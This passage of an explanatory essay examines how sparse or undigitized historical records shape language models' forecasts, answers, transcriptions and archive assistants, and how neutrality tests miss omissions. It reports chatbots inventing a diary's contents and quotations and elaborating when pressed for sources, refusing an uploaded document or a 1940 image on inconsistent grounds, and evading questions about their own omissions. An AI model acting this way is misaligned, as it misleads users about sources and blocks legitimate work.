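In an invented example, crises in two countries both end in collapse, and an honest forecast would give each a 30 percent chance, for a score of 0.49. The first crisis is well documented, so $w$ is 0.5, and the second is obscure, so $w$ is 0.1. The forecasts rise to 65 and 37 percent, and the scores fall to 0.12 and 0.40. A researcher might conclude that the model forecasts much better for the first country, although its honest forecasts were equally good. The formula assumes that memory always helps, which isn't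 true if the model has memorized the wrong outcome.

Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff can't reliably detect whether it was trained on the answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have been trained on the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because training data includes more background on events that happen soon after the cutoff.

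Training on later data can improve or worsen a model's results in a back-test. In *DatedGPT* (2026), models trained on later text earned higher simulated returns from trading on news headlines than matched models without it. But *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) found that later versions of models for forecasting market returns typically did worse than versions trained only up to the forecast date.

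Web searches limited to earlier dates can also reveal later outcomes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked high, although it became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even when every page predates the cutoff, the ranking can reflect what people cared about later. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on nearly 400 questions each and found that leaked information substantially inflated forecasting scores.

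Paleka and colleagues identify another bias in question sets built from old news. News reports cover things that happened more than things that didn't, much as one version of the invented corpus included 60 percent of the collapses in poorly documented countries but only 20 percent of the quiet endings. A model could do well on such a test by overestimating how often crises turn into disasters.

### Forecasts by region

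No published study appears to link forecast error to digitization. The closest evidence concerns how much news coverage a country's conflicts receive. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) counted English-language articles per violent event or protest in 22 countries and found ratios from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Nemkova then asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether deaths over a 30-day period would be more than 30 percent above their recent level.

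The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The logistic regression, a simple statistical method, used only figures on recent violence.

| | Least covered | Middle | Most covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that escalated | 25% | 22% | 4% |
| Always predicting escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
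| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |

Llama's score was highest for the least covered countries only because it predicted escalation in all 210 cases there. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the most covered countries, so it missed the five escalations that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of forecasting.

The comparison with logistic regression isn't quite fair because the models received only a country's name and the dates, which gave them little to distinguish one month in Myanmar from the next. When Nemkova added the number of violent events in each of three earlier months, overall scores fell from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. But those counts left out deaths and stopped before the period that the regression used, so the result doesn't show that better evidence wouldn't help. Nemkova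 acknowledges that the study can't show whether training text caused the pattern.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) supplied GPT-4 with summaries of recent news and weekly death counts. Its average error in forecasting monthly deaths fell from 218 to 94 for Israel and from 176 to 97 for Iran. The error barely changed for Ethiopia and Sudan, and rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia.

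This might mean that retrieval helps most where there is more news to retrieve, but the published figures are doubtful. GPT-4's results for Ethiopia are identical with and without retrieval on every measure. Its error for Israel with retrieval also matches Llama 2's error without retrieval to the last digit. Some of the results may have been mixed up.

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested the link between memory and forecasting more directly, though not by region. They asked four recent models about 1,300 questions settled in 2023 and 2024 on a prediction market, a site where people bet on events. They compared each model's forecast on a new question with how well it had remembered the ten most similar old ones. Forecast errors were smaller when recall was better. Recall of unrelated old questions didn't show the same relationship, so the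 link isn't just because some models are better at everything.

Bhaskara and colleagues found that models forecast worst when they misremembered the outcomes of similar questions. A model's squared error was about 0.20 higher when it misremembered the outcomes of all ten similar questions, and about 0.07 higher when it remembered none of them, than when it remembered the outcome but got some details wrong. If the same holds for older events, a distorted record could harm forecasts more than an empty one. However, thin training text may have caused both the poor recall and the poor forecasts, and the questions concern recent events that people cared enough about to bet on.

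## Advice, omissions and the appearance of neutrality

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice or an explanation has no known outcome to check the answer against, unlike a researcher scoring a forecast. Omissions are especially hard to notice because everything in the answer may be true.

### Four kinds of failure

Waddington chose forest management as a test because the subject is uncontroversial, so there was no obvious reason for models to leave out Indigenous practice. All of them left it out. When Waddington asked why, they apologized and supplied the missing material but did not answer the question. An explanation came only after a second challenge, when one model replied that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework".

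In April 2026, ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier from 1940 but drew one from 1941. It explained that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology, although Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. That explanation is weak evidence about why it treated the two requests differently, because models' accounts of their own behavior are unreliable.

Waddington identified four types of failure from sessions with seven chatbots. The types describe what a user sees, and the causes in the table are inferences from the examples.

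| Type | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Structural absence | Forestry answers leave out Indigenous practice | Patterns in the training text, or post-training that rewards a standard answer |
| Governed suppression | A chatbot identifies the record of a 1939 conference between Hitler and his commanders, then claims it can't process the document | Post-training, or software that screens requests and replies |
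| Representational distortion | A description of an antisemitic election poster presents caricatures of Jewish politicians as idealized "Aryans" | Misreading of an image |
| Epistemic instability | Gemini attributes a passage from *Mein Kampf* to a book by the British military writer Liddell Hart | Poor recall, and chance variation between answers |

Unscanned archives aren't needed to explain any of these examples. The refusal concerned a document that Waddington had uploaded, so the model didn't need to have learned about it in training. *Mein Kampf* is one of the best-known books of the twentieth century. The models could describe Indigenous forestry when asked, so gaps in scanning can't explain the omission on their own, though they might contribute indirectly. If most of the texts about forestry in a model's training data describe Western methods, the model may learn to cover only those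 by default.

Waddington argues that failures which recur across companies and political systems are not bugs that a patch will fix. But companies may train on much of the same web text and use similar post-training, so the recurrence alone isn't enough to identify a cause. The sessions also can't show how often chatbots fail, because Waddington's students work on genocide and political violence, which chatbots handle badly, and the account gives no count of the sessions that went well. One of those led Waddington to previously unfamiliar Japanese foreign ministry records.

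The sessions do show how much a user needs to know to catch a failure. In one, ChatGPT linked to what it called a scholarly resource on *Der Giftpilz*, the antisemitic children's book. The link led to a neo-Nazi edition that honored the publisher as a martyr. Waddington recognized this only after opening the file.

### A diary that is not online

*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes a case that does involve an undigitized record. Sand teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University and gives students a paragraph from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old girl, identified as Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online. In August 1944 she wrote about newspaper reports of mass suicide by Japanese civilians on Saipan, a Pacific island that American forces had captured more than a month earlier. She hoped to be "no weaker than the Japanese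 women who made the ultimate sacrifice". She was in the Japanese countryside at the time and never visited Saipan.

Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko S. had written about the island. Gemini Pro described her as a typist for a company there. It said the diary opened with "Now begins our cave life", a phrase that popular online accounts of the battle take from an unidentified soldier's diary. It also described a shift from pride to "profound disillusionment". ChatGPT invented several lines of direct quotation. DeepSeek said it was not aware of any widely known records of such a diary.

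Gemini's invention nearly reversed the meaning of the diary by turning a schoolgirl who repeated wartime propaganda into a disillusioned witness. Sand points out that most English-language references linking Saipan and Japan concern the battle, so the chatbots filled the gap with the best-documented story. A student who believed the answer would have missed the evidence that makes the real diary useful, which shows how news and propaganda reached people at home.

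The missing scan doesn't fully explain the inventions, though, because DeepSeek presumably lacked the diary too and still gave an honest answer. The way developers train a model to respond when it lacks information evidently matters too. When Sand asked Gemini Pro and ChatGPT further questions and requested sources, both elaborated on their inventions. But Sand calls the test a quick search and hesitates to generalize from it. Repeating it might have produced an honest answer from Gemini or an invented one from DeepSeek.

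### Less varied than a web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how much variety chatbots offer across many questions, which individual sessions can't show. They gave each of 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 200 differently worded requests, such as one for an essay, on each of 155 topics. The topics included general subjects, such as nuclear weapons, as well as historical events and people from 12 countries. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, then grouped claims that meant the same thing.

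If $p_i$ is the share of claims that fall into group $i$, the diversity of the answers is

$$D=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right).$$

With four equally common groups of claims, $D$ is 4. If one group makes up 70 percent of the claims and the other three make up 10 percent each, $D$ falls to about 2.6, because most answers repeat the same thing.

Ecologists use this measure to compare the variety of species in different places. A sample misses more of a varied source than of a repetitive one, so Wright and colleagues estimated how complete each sample was from the numbers of claims that appeared only once or twice. The estimate of lost medieval literature used similar counts of surviving manuscripts. Wright and colleagues then reduced the chatbots' samples until they were equally complete. For the comparison with web search, they used up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. Those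 pages were often a less complete sample than the chatbots' answers, so the study probably underestimates how varied the search results are.

Even so, search scored higher than every system. Its average diversity was 3,110, which is 18.7 percent higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5's information was at least 18.7 percent less varied than search, but 2,621 is about 16 percent lower than 3,110.

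Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more, which would lead them to repeat the same claims. Although the training experiments showed that larger models recall rare facts better, they may not mention those facts in response to an open request.

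Retrieval raised average diversity from about 940 to about 1,600. Topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than most. Retrieval helped more for countries whose topics returned more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73). Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, which may have given them fewer local sources for other countries.

The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the answers reflected significantly more of the English articles' content. They didn't reflect significantly more of the local-language articles' content for any country. The study concerns people who ask in English, so it doesn't show whether asking in the local language would close the gap.

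The search comparison describes what many people would see in total, but one person reads only a single answer or a few web pages, and a chatbot's answer might cover more than the first web page in the search results. The measure also counts false claims toward variety, so an invented diary would raise a model's score. Wright and colleagues chose only topics with reasonably developed English Wikipedia articles, which leaves out most of the subjects that poor digitization would affect. Their study shows narrow answers on well-documented subjects, much like the forestry case.

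### What readers notice

A reader who sees only one answer can't tell how much it resembles the other 199, but can judge its tone and apparent slant. The political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed Americans pairs of answers to political questions, without naming the models, and asked them to judge the slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarizes 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school.

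Telling a model to be neutral significantly reduced the slant readers perceived in its answers, particularly among Republicans. The instruction may have made the answers fairer, but it gave the model no new knowledge. The survey measured how neutral the answers seemed to readers, not how complete they were. If both answers in a pair left out the same people, comparing them would not reveal the omission.

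An answer can also influence readers without containing any errors. Shu, Karell and colleagues compared GPT-4o's summaries of historical events with Wikipedia's in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026). Their 1,912 participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments (*AI biases can influence people's perception of history*, 2026). Karell reports in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that even accurate, unprompted summaries could shift people's opinions. The effects were modest, though Karell thinks they could add up for frequent users.

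A confident style may make readers less likely to look for omissions. *Generative AI and historical authority*, from the US National Council on Public History, describes the assured, concise voice of museum labels as one reason people trust museums. Chatbots often write in a similar voice, but visitors can question the institution behind a museum label.

*Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a chatbot for civil rights archives, argues that professional historians will trust an impersonal chatbot less than they trust other experts, even anonymous ones. The paper also predicts that historians will trust chatbots for some tasks, and suggests that users may prefer one guided result to a list they have to sort through. The chatbot's developers want to test these expectations in larger experiments.

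### Talking with a model from 1930

*Time Machine Experiments* tested whether a conversation could change people's beliefs about the past. It built on research finding that most people overestimate the morality of earlier generations. The experiment randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to one of two models, with 121 assigned to talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

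Participants then chatted with their model and tried to predict how it would judge four situations, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. They received feedback after each guess, talked with the model again, and repeated the ratings.

| Average rating of people 100 years ago | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who used talkie | 5.49 | 4.66 |
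| Participants who used GPT-5.5 | 5.54 | 5.39 |

Ratings of people today hardly changed. The main measure, the rating of people today minus the rating of people 100 years ago, rose by 0.87 points in the talkie group and 0.08 in the GPT-5.5 group, a difference of 0.79 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). The effect size was 0.56 standard deviations, which researchers usually call medium. The share of participants who thought people valued morality less today than 100 years ago fell from 61 to 41 percent with talkie and from 54 to 50 percent with GPT-5.5.

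Sessions with a median length of 22 minutes therefore changed participants' beliefs about a whole generation. The experiment doesn't show that the new beliefs were more accurate. It also doesn't show that they lasted, because participants gave their second ratings right after the conversation. Participants also knew which kind of model they were using, and talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in style, ability and cutoff date.

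The prediction task may also have made the past look more uniform than talkie's answers did. Talkie could judge the same situation differently each time, so the researchers fixed one answer in advance, favoring the position it took most often. For example, if talkie condemned something in six of ten answers and approved of it in the other four, participants would have to predict condemnation. Talkie's corpus already leaves out people who published nothing, and this step would also hide some of the disagreement among those who did publish.

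### What a neutrality test can detect

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the company's own test of political neutrality. The test gives a model two requests on the same issue from opposing sides, such as to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. A language model acting as grader then checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, the scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

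A model can pass a test of even-handedness and still give an incomplete account. Suppose all the surviving evidence about a strike in 1900 comes from the owners' letters and the union's newspaper, and the migrant workers brought in to replace the strikers left no record. A model writes one essay for the owners and another for the union, equally detailed and well supported, but neither describes how the strike looked to the migrants. The test would rate the pair as even-handed because it compares the essays only with each other, and both have the same omission.

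Anthropic also records how often models acknowledge opposing arguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of its answers, more than any other model. This measure wouldn't reveal the omission either, since the owners' essay could satisfy it by mentioning the union's case.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts omission as a form of bias. One of its five measures, "asymmetric coverage", penalizes answers that emphasize one perspective or leave out others where several legitimate views exist. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers.

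This measure works only if the grader recognizes that something is missing. A model grader might notice that a forestry answer leaves out Indigenous practice, because models could describe it when Waddington asked. But models didn't mention it unprompted, so a grader might overlook it too unless its instructions or a reference answer included it. No grader could supply the migrants' view of the strike from a record that doesn't contain it.

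OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, and it doesn't measure how often answers about history leave things out. The test's topics came from American party platforms and cultural disputes, where each side has many advocates. OpenAI also excluded web search, so the test doesn't cover the choice of sources, which led to differences between countries in the study by Wright and colleagues.

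Using a second model as a grader doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. The models may have agreed more often because they apply the rules more consistently, but they may also overlook the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them, while neutral and seemingly helpful, didn't do what the user had asked.

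Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it. Its test and OpenAI's can detect a model that helps one party more than the other. A test for missing perspectives would need something to compare answers with, such as a list of relevant groups and sources drawn up by historians. Even that list would leave out people historians don't know about.

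### The US government's definition

The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) defines unbiased AI by two principles and requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow them. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Under "truth-seeking", models must put historical accuracy first and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

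The rule for developers depends on intent, so it doesn't clearly cover a slant that nobody intended, such as one inherited from a library's choice of newspapers. The truth-seeking principle applies regardless of intent. Gemini's invented diary would violate it, while DeepSeek's reply fits it well. The forestry omission is harder to classify because the answers may have contained no false statements, and the models had no gap in the evidence to acknowledge, since reliable information was available.

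Hall, one of the researchers behind the survey of slant, objected in the essay *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had given no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from OMB, the White House budget office, gives agencies some guidance on what to ask of companies. At a minimum, agencies must request documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model, system or data. If they need more, they can ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. They can also ask what instructions a model has for when reliable information is incomplete, and request features that show an answer's sources.

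Those last two requests could help agencies find gaps. But a company can supply a summary of its model without a separate summary of its data, so an agency may learn how evenly the model treats two parties but not which languages or decades its training text covers. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued contract templates for applying the principles in October 2026 and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory.

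A separate proposal could affect developers who try to correct imbalances in the record. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a draft policy statement about AI and ideology. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the agency warns in the draft that secretly training a model to distort factual answers may deceive consumers. It gives the example of a company that tries to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

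Adding well-sourced material about Indigenous forestry wouldn't distort any facts, but a developer might worry that regulators would see it as ideological, especially if the developer had given some sources more weight to make up for missing ones. The draft's objection is to undisclosed distortion, so publishing the method and the reasons for it would probably reduce that risk.

### Whether to state the gap

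Users often need a confident answer. Someone asking when a treaty was signed gains nothing from a paragraph on colonial archives, and people would soon skip a warning attached to every answer. A model also can't reliably list what it never learned. If it tries to name missing perspectives, it may invent them, as Gemini invented a diary. Its denials can be wrong too. ChatGPT told Waddington that Goebbels had never mentioned *Der Giftpilz*, but Waddington had already checked the reference.

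However, leaving users to find the gaps favors those who already know the subject. Waddington had to challenge the models twice to get an explanation of the forestry omission, and a newcomer would have had no reason to challenge them. A diary that looked real and came with praise for its importance could have misled Sand's students. None of the experiments described here tested whether telling readers what an answer leaves out improves their judgment, so the benefit of such warnings is uncertain.

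The two cases call for different remedies. In the forestry case, the models knew the missing material, so a sentence or two about Indigenous practice would have been better than a warning that the answer might be incomplete. In the diary case, a model needed to say that it didn't know of the diary, without falsely concluding from its absence online that it didn't exist. "I found no record of this diary" would be true and would leave a student free to ask a librarian.

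## Attempts to fill the gaps

Researchers have measured the effects of using AI models to transcribe old documents and of giving chatbots an archive's own files to answer from. There is much less evidence on whether new scanning programs, heavier weighting of scarce text, or notices about missing sources improve models' answers. Most of these are still proposals, or projects whose effect on models nobody has measured.

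### Transcription by AI models

AI has made it practical to transcribe handwritten collections that few institutions could afford to transcribe by hand. Historians scanned about 100,000 pages of port books, which record British ships and cargoes from 1565 onward, and used AI to extract details of individual voyages, according to the University of Southampton's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain’s vast historic shipping trade* (2026). Craig Lambert, who led the project, said that the work would have taken years without AI, but that people still had to check the results. Neil Cummins, a professor at the London School of Economics, plans to transcribe 1.2 million handwritten wills held by the National Archives.

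Small projects can do this too. The University of New Mexico's *Research Sketches* (2026) describes a system that used Gemini and Claude to process 300 images of medieval documents. It took two hours to set up and about 12 hours to run for each register.

Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, examined the errors such models make. Levchenko gave 11 models 1,030 pages from Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. Nobody had published transcriptions of these pages, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The main measure was the character error rate. If a transcript has $S$ wrong characters, $D$ missing ones and $I$ extra ones, and the correct text has $N$ characters, then

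$$\text{character error rate}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

The table shows some of the results. The conventional systems read a sample of 100 pages, and the last column counts only letters specific to the period.

| System | Character error rate | Error rate on period letters |
|---|---|---|
| Surya (conventional OCR) | 46.0% | – |
| Transkribus (conventional OCR) | 26.9% | – |
| Tesseract (conventional OCR) | 21.6% | – |
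| Llama 4 Scout | 15.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7.3% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Specialist model trained on 575 corrected pages | 1.8% | – |

The AI models were far more accurate than conventional software, but a specialist model was more accurate still. Levchenko needed 575 hand-corrected pages to train it, more than many archives can afford. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate also ranged from 0.1 percent on its best page to 21 percent on its worst, which an average doesn't show. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more accurate.

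Many of the errors modernized the text. A Russian spelling reform in 1918 abolished several letters, and publishers have since reprinted Pushkin and Tolstoy in the new spelling. The models often replaced the abolished letters with modern ones or dropped them. The letter ї appeared about eight times per document in books from the 1750s to the 1770s, but the models kept only 2 to 30 percent of its occurrences, depending on the model.

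Some models also made the opposite mistake, inserting medieval letters that Peter the Great had removed from ordinary printing decades before these books appeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document. When Levchenko described the period to the models in Russian, the average fell from 0.23 to 0.13 insertions per document, a change small enough to be chance.

Levchenko argues that models treat all old Russian as one style, and that this is a basic limit of models trained on texts without dates attached. The first claim fits the errors well, but the second is doubtful because Claude 3.7 inserted no archaic letters and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted almost none. Levchenko also couldn't inspect any model's training text, so the explanation is an inference.

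Wrong spelling matters a great deal to historians of the language and could mislead anyone who uses spelling to date a text. It probably matters less for teaching a model facts, since a sentence about a flood still describes the flood after its spelling is modernized. Invented content is worse, such as the modern facts that newer transcription systems inserted into talkie's source texts. Levine and colleagues didn't report how often this happened.

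The character error rate is a poor guide to this danger. If software replaces an eight-letter surname on a page of 1,600 characters, the error rate rises by at most half a percentage point, but the record names the wrong person. *When Low CER is Not Enough*, by Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, examines such inventions in documents from Uruguay's dictatorship, where a wrong name could have serious consequences. In pilot tests for *Lighthouse*, the chatbot for civil rights archives, AI transcripts of handwriting were fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable on the names of people, organizations and places. The developers kept their older, messier OCR text because they preferred losing information to inventing it.

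Models can also leave things out. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of using AI to read the registers of the royal prison in colonial Havana. The model typically erred by skipping something, such as a marginal note, a second offense or the line recording a prisoner's death. Sanjurjo points out that anyone who checks a transcript against the page will notice an invented detail but will miss an omission unless they look for it. A corpus built from such transcripts could have a very low error rate and still record fewer deaths than the registers do.

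Asking a second model to correct the transcript sometimes helps. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* compared corrected and uncorrected OCR on 94 passages from Swiss newspapers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the character error rate by an average of 45 percent across five OCR systems. A smaller model, Qwen3 32B, raised it by 2 percent because it added text of its own. Levchenko (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* that correction made the Russian transcripts worse, but cites work on English manuscripts in which correction reduced the error rate from 5–7 percent to 1.8 percent.

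The same review cites a comparison in which commercial models did best on English and worse on other scripts. Page layout can also cause trouble. HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* describes tests on Chinese newspapers from the 1940s, which print text in vertical columns from right to left. On complex pages, the Chinese model Doubao failed badly to follow the layout, and the library blames training on modern left-to-right web text. Better transcription could therefore widen the gap between languages, at least at first, because it works best on the languages that already have the most digital text.

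Commercial incentives may not favor historians' needs either. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), by Farr, Jack and Polay, argues that companies developed many of the new tools to produce training text for language models, and that the output is often of little use in the humanities. A historian tracing one family can't accept the few wrong names that a developer may tolerate in a billion words.

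### Assistants that answer from an archive

The Swiss newspaper study also tested retrieval and compared search methods. It used 384 questions and an index of 500,000 passages from 1762 to 2001. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, mainly on whether their facts agreed with a reference answer. The table gives the scores when the system retrieved ten passages per question.

| Search method | Uncorrected OCR | AI-corrected OCR |
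|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 56.2% | 57.5% |
| Keywords and meaning | 61.4% | 62.6% |
| Keywords and meaning, with results re-sorted by relevance | 63.6% | 65.9% |

Better searching raised scores on the uncorrected text by about 7 points, while correcting the OCR raised them by only 1 to 2 points. An archive with little money might therefore improve its search before retranscribing everything. The result applies to printed newspapers whose OCR was already fairly good, and correction might matter more for handwriting. Every version searched the same passages, so the study doesn't show what an assistant misses when the relevant newspaper isn't in the index.

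An assistant can find only what someone has digitized and indexed, which at the US National Archives is a small fraction of the paper records. Searches can also miss pages that have been scanned. *Lighthouse* describes a printed document whose OCR transcript contained only two words, so no search for its subject would find it.

In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, Finn and Khosrowi argue that archives blur two tasks when they present AI assistants to users. One is finding relevant documents, which the assistants can do well even when the user doesn't know the words the documents use. The other is answering historical questions, which normally requires someone to choose sources, consider who wrote them and why, and compare them with other evidence. For example, the European Parliament's assistant, which uses Claude, invites people to type a search and then tells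 them to enter a question. One of its suggested questions is "What was the Maastricht Treaty?"

Finn and Khosrowi also object to publicity that describes the archives as speaking directly to citizens, and to a pilot assistant at the US National Archives that called itself an "Expert Archivist". They worry that users will forget how many people selected and shaped the documents before the chatbot summarized them. The concern is reasonable, but their paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't test what users believe. They acknowledge that the chatbot's answers sometimes include warnings about possible bias in the documents and make clear that the answers are based only on those documents.

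*Lighthouse* takes a more cautious approach with a chatbot that answers questions about the papers of John Henry McCray, who ran a Black newspaper in South Carolina and helped found a political party when the state's Democrats excluded Black voters. The team wrote questions about the collection in advance. For questions of interpretation, three graduate students answered separately, a historian combined their answers, and another expert reviewed the result. One version of the chatbot returns these prepared answers with sources. Another uses a language model that can respond to any question but doesn't cite sources. A hybrid starts with a language model and switches to the prepared answers when a question seems risky or the model's answer seems uncertain.

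The version with prepared answers scored highest on 50 factual questions, which was almost inevitable because the team had built it from the same set of questions. The result shows that looking up a known answer is reliable, but a prepared list can't help a user whose question nobody anticipated. The test of interpretive questions had only ten items and compared the chatbots' wording with short reference answers. The expert reviewer had given one of those reference answers a 1 for comprehensiveness, the lowest mark in the published example, and called it far too short to be useful.

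### Agents that do archival research

An agent can search repeatedly instead of answering from one set of results. As *The Agents Are Waking Up* explains, it plans a series of steps, checks the result of each and revises the plan, sometimes for hours and at a cost of hundreds of dollars.

In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026), a historian, argues that systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra can increasingly do the kind of research professional historians do, from start to finish. Humphries had earlier published a case in which the model did such research. If the case is typical, capable agents could learn more from sparse records. A person who appears once in each of five collections may be too obscure for a model to remember from training, but an agent could find one mention and use it to search for the next.

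Other historians objected that the case didn't represent what they do, and Humphries calls this an important criticism. One success also can't show how often agents fail. Measuring that would require research problems from both well-documented and poorly documented places, with answers that historians have checked but not published.

Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, reports early results from using GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on open historical problems, including the spread of alchemical knowledge. Breen expects collaborations between historians and these models to produce many advances, and thinks this wasn't true a year earlier. But one of Breen's criteria for a suitable problem is that the data needed to solve it is fully digitized and accessible. The models may therefore speed up research most on well-scanned subjects, and leave historians of other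 subjects further behind.

Language models can still help historians use material that someone scanned long ago and never used. *Bottlenecks, Side Quests, and the Calculus of Historical Research* describes how Blevins used Claude Code and Gemini to build an interactive website from tables of mail delivery times that had been on a laptop for 14 years. The work took about six sessions of one to two hours each.

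### New scans and heavier weights

Developers use new library datasets, as TypewriterLM's did with the Harvard books. It is harder to establish whether a particular collection improves a model's knowledge, but *Lighthouse* includes a small test. Its developers trained one version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the McCray papers and then on 2,000 general questions and answers, and trained a second version on only the general questions and answers. The first version did better on the test's 50 factual questions about the collection.

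The comparison is useful because the two versions differed only in whether they had learned from the archive. But the developers ended training with ten passes through the papers, which probably gave the papers far more influence than they would have as a tiny part of a large corpus. The scores measure similarity of wording as well as accuracy.

A new collection is usually tiny beside a commercial training corpus. If each of the 100,000 scanned port book pages yielded 300 tokens, they would total 30 million tokens, about 0.0002 percent of a 14-trillion-token corpus. Most voyages would appear only once, too rarely for the models in Lu and Zhang's experiments to learn them, so a model trained on the port books might not retain details of any ship. Retrieval suits such records better, though a model could still learn broader findings from historians' publications, for example that most of Britain's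 overseas trade was with Europe and not its colonies.

Scanning also preserves records, whether or not it improves AI models. The Havana prison registers are part of the British Library's Endangered Archives Programme, which funds the digitization of vulnerable collections around the world. No published study appears to have compared models trained with and without the programme's collections.

Developers can give scarce text more influence by sampling it more often. A common method raises each source's size to a power between 0 and 1. If source $i$ contains $n_i$ tokens, its share of the training text becomes

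$$p_i=\frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, each source keeps its natural share, and with $\alpha=0$ all sources get the same share. In the Harvard books, English has about 146 times as many tokens as Arabic. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 would reduce that ratio to about 12 to 1, but training would then use each Arabic page about 12 times as often as each English one.

Repeating texts during training might make some facts frequent enough for a model to remember, but it doesn't supply the varied wordings that also help models learn. Each extra pass uses training that could have gone to new text and gives OCR errors more influence. Repetition also can't add a missing point of view. If officials wrote all the surviving records of a colony, repeating them 12 times would teach the model the officials' account more thoroughly.

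### Communities that do not want their records used

More scanning isn't always welcome. Sanjurjo notes that the empire recorded its subjects chiefly to control, repress and punish them. The prisoners in the Havana registers never agreed to be listed in a searchable database, and the people named in more recent records, or their children, may still be alive.

Some communities want digital records but not outside control of them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech-recognition tools to help transcribe decades of recordings of Māori speakers. It has refused to hand its data to large technology companies, arguing that Māori should decide how others use their language and benefit from it. In the CARE principles, published in 2019, Indigenous data specialists likewise asked institutions to recognize Indigenous peoples' authority over data about them.

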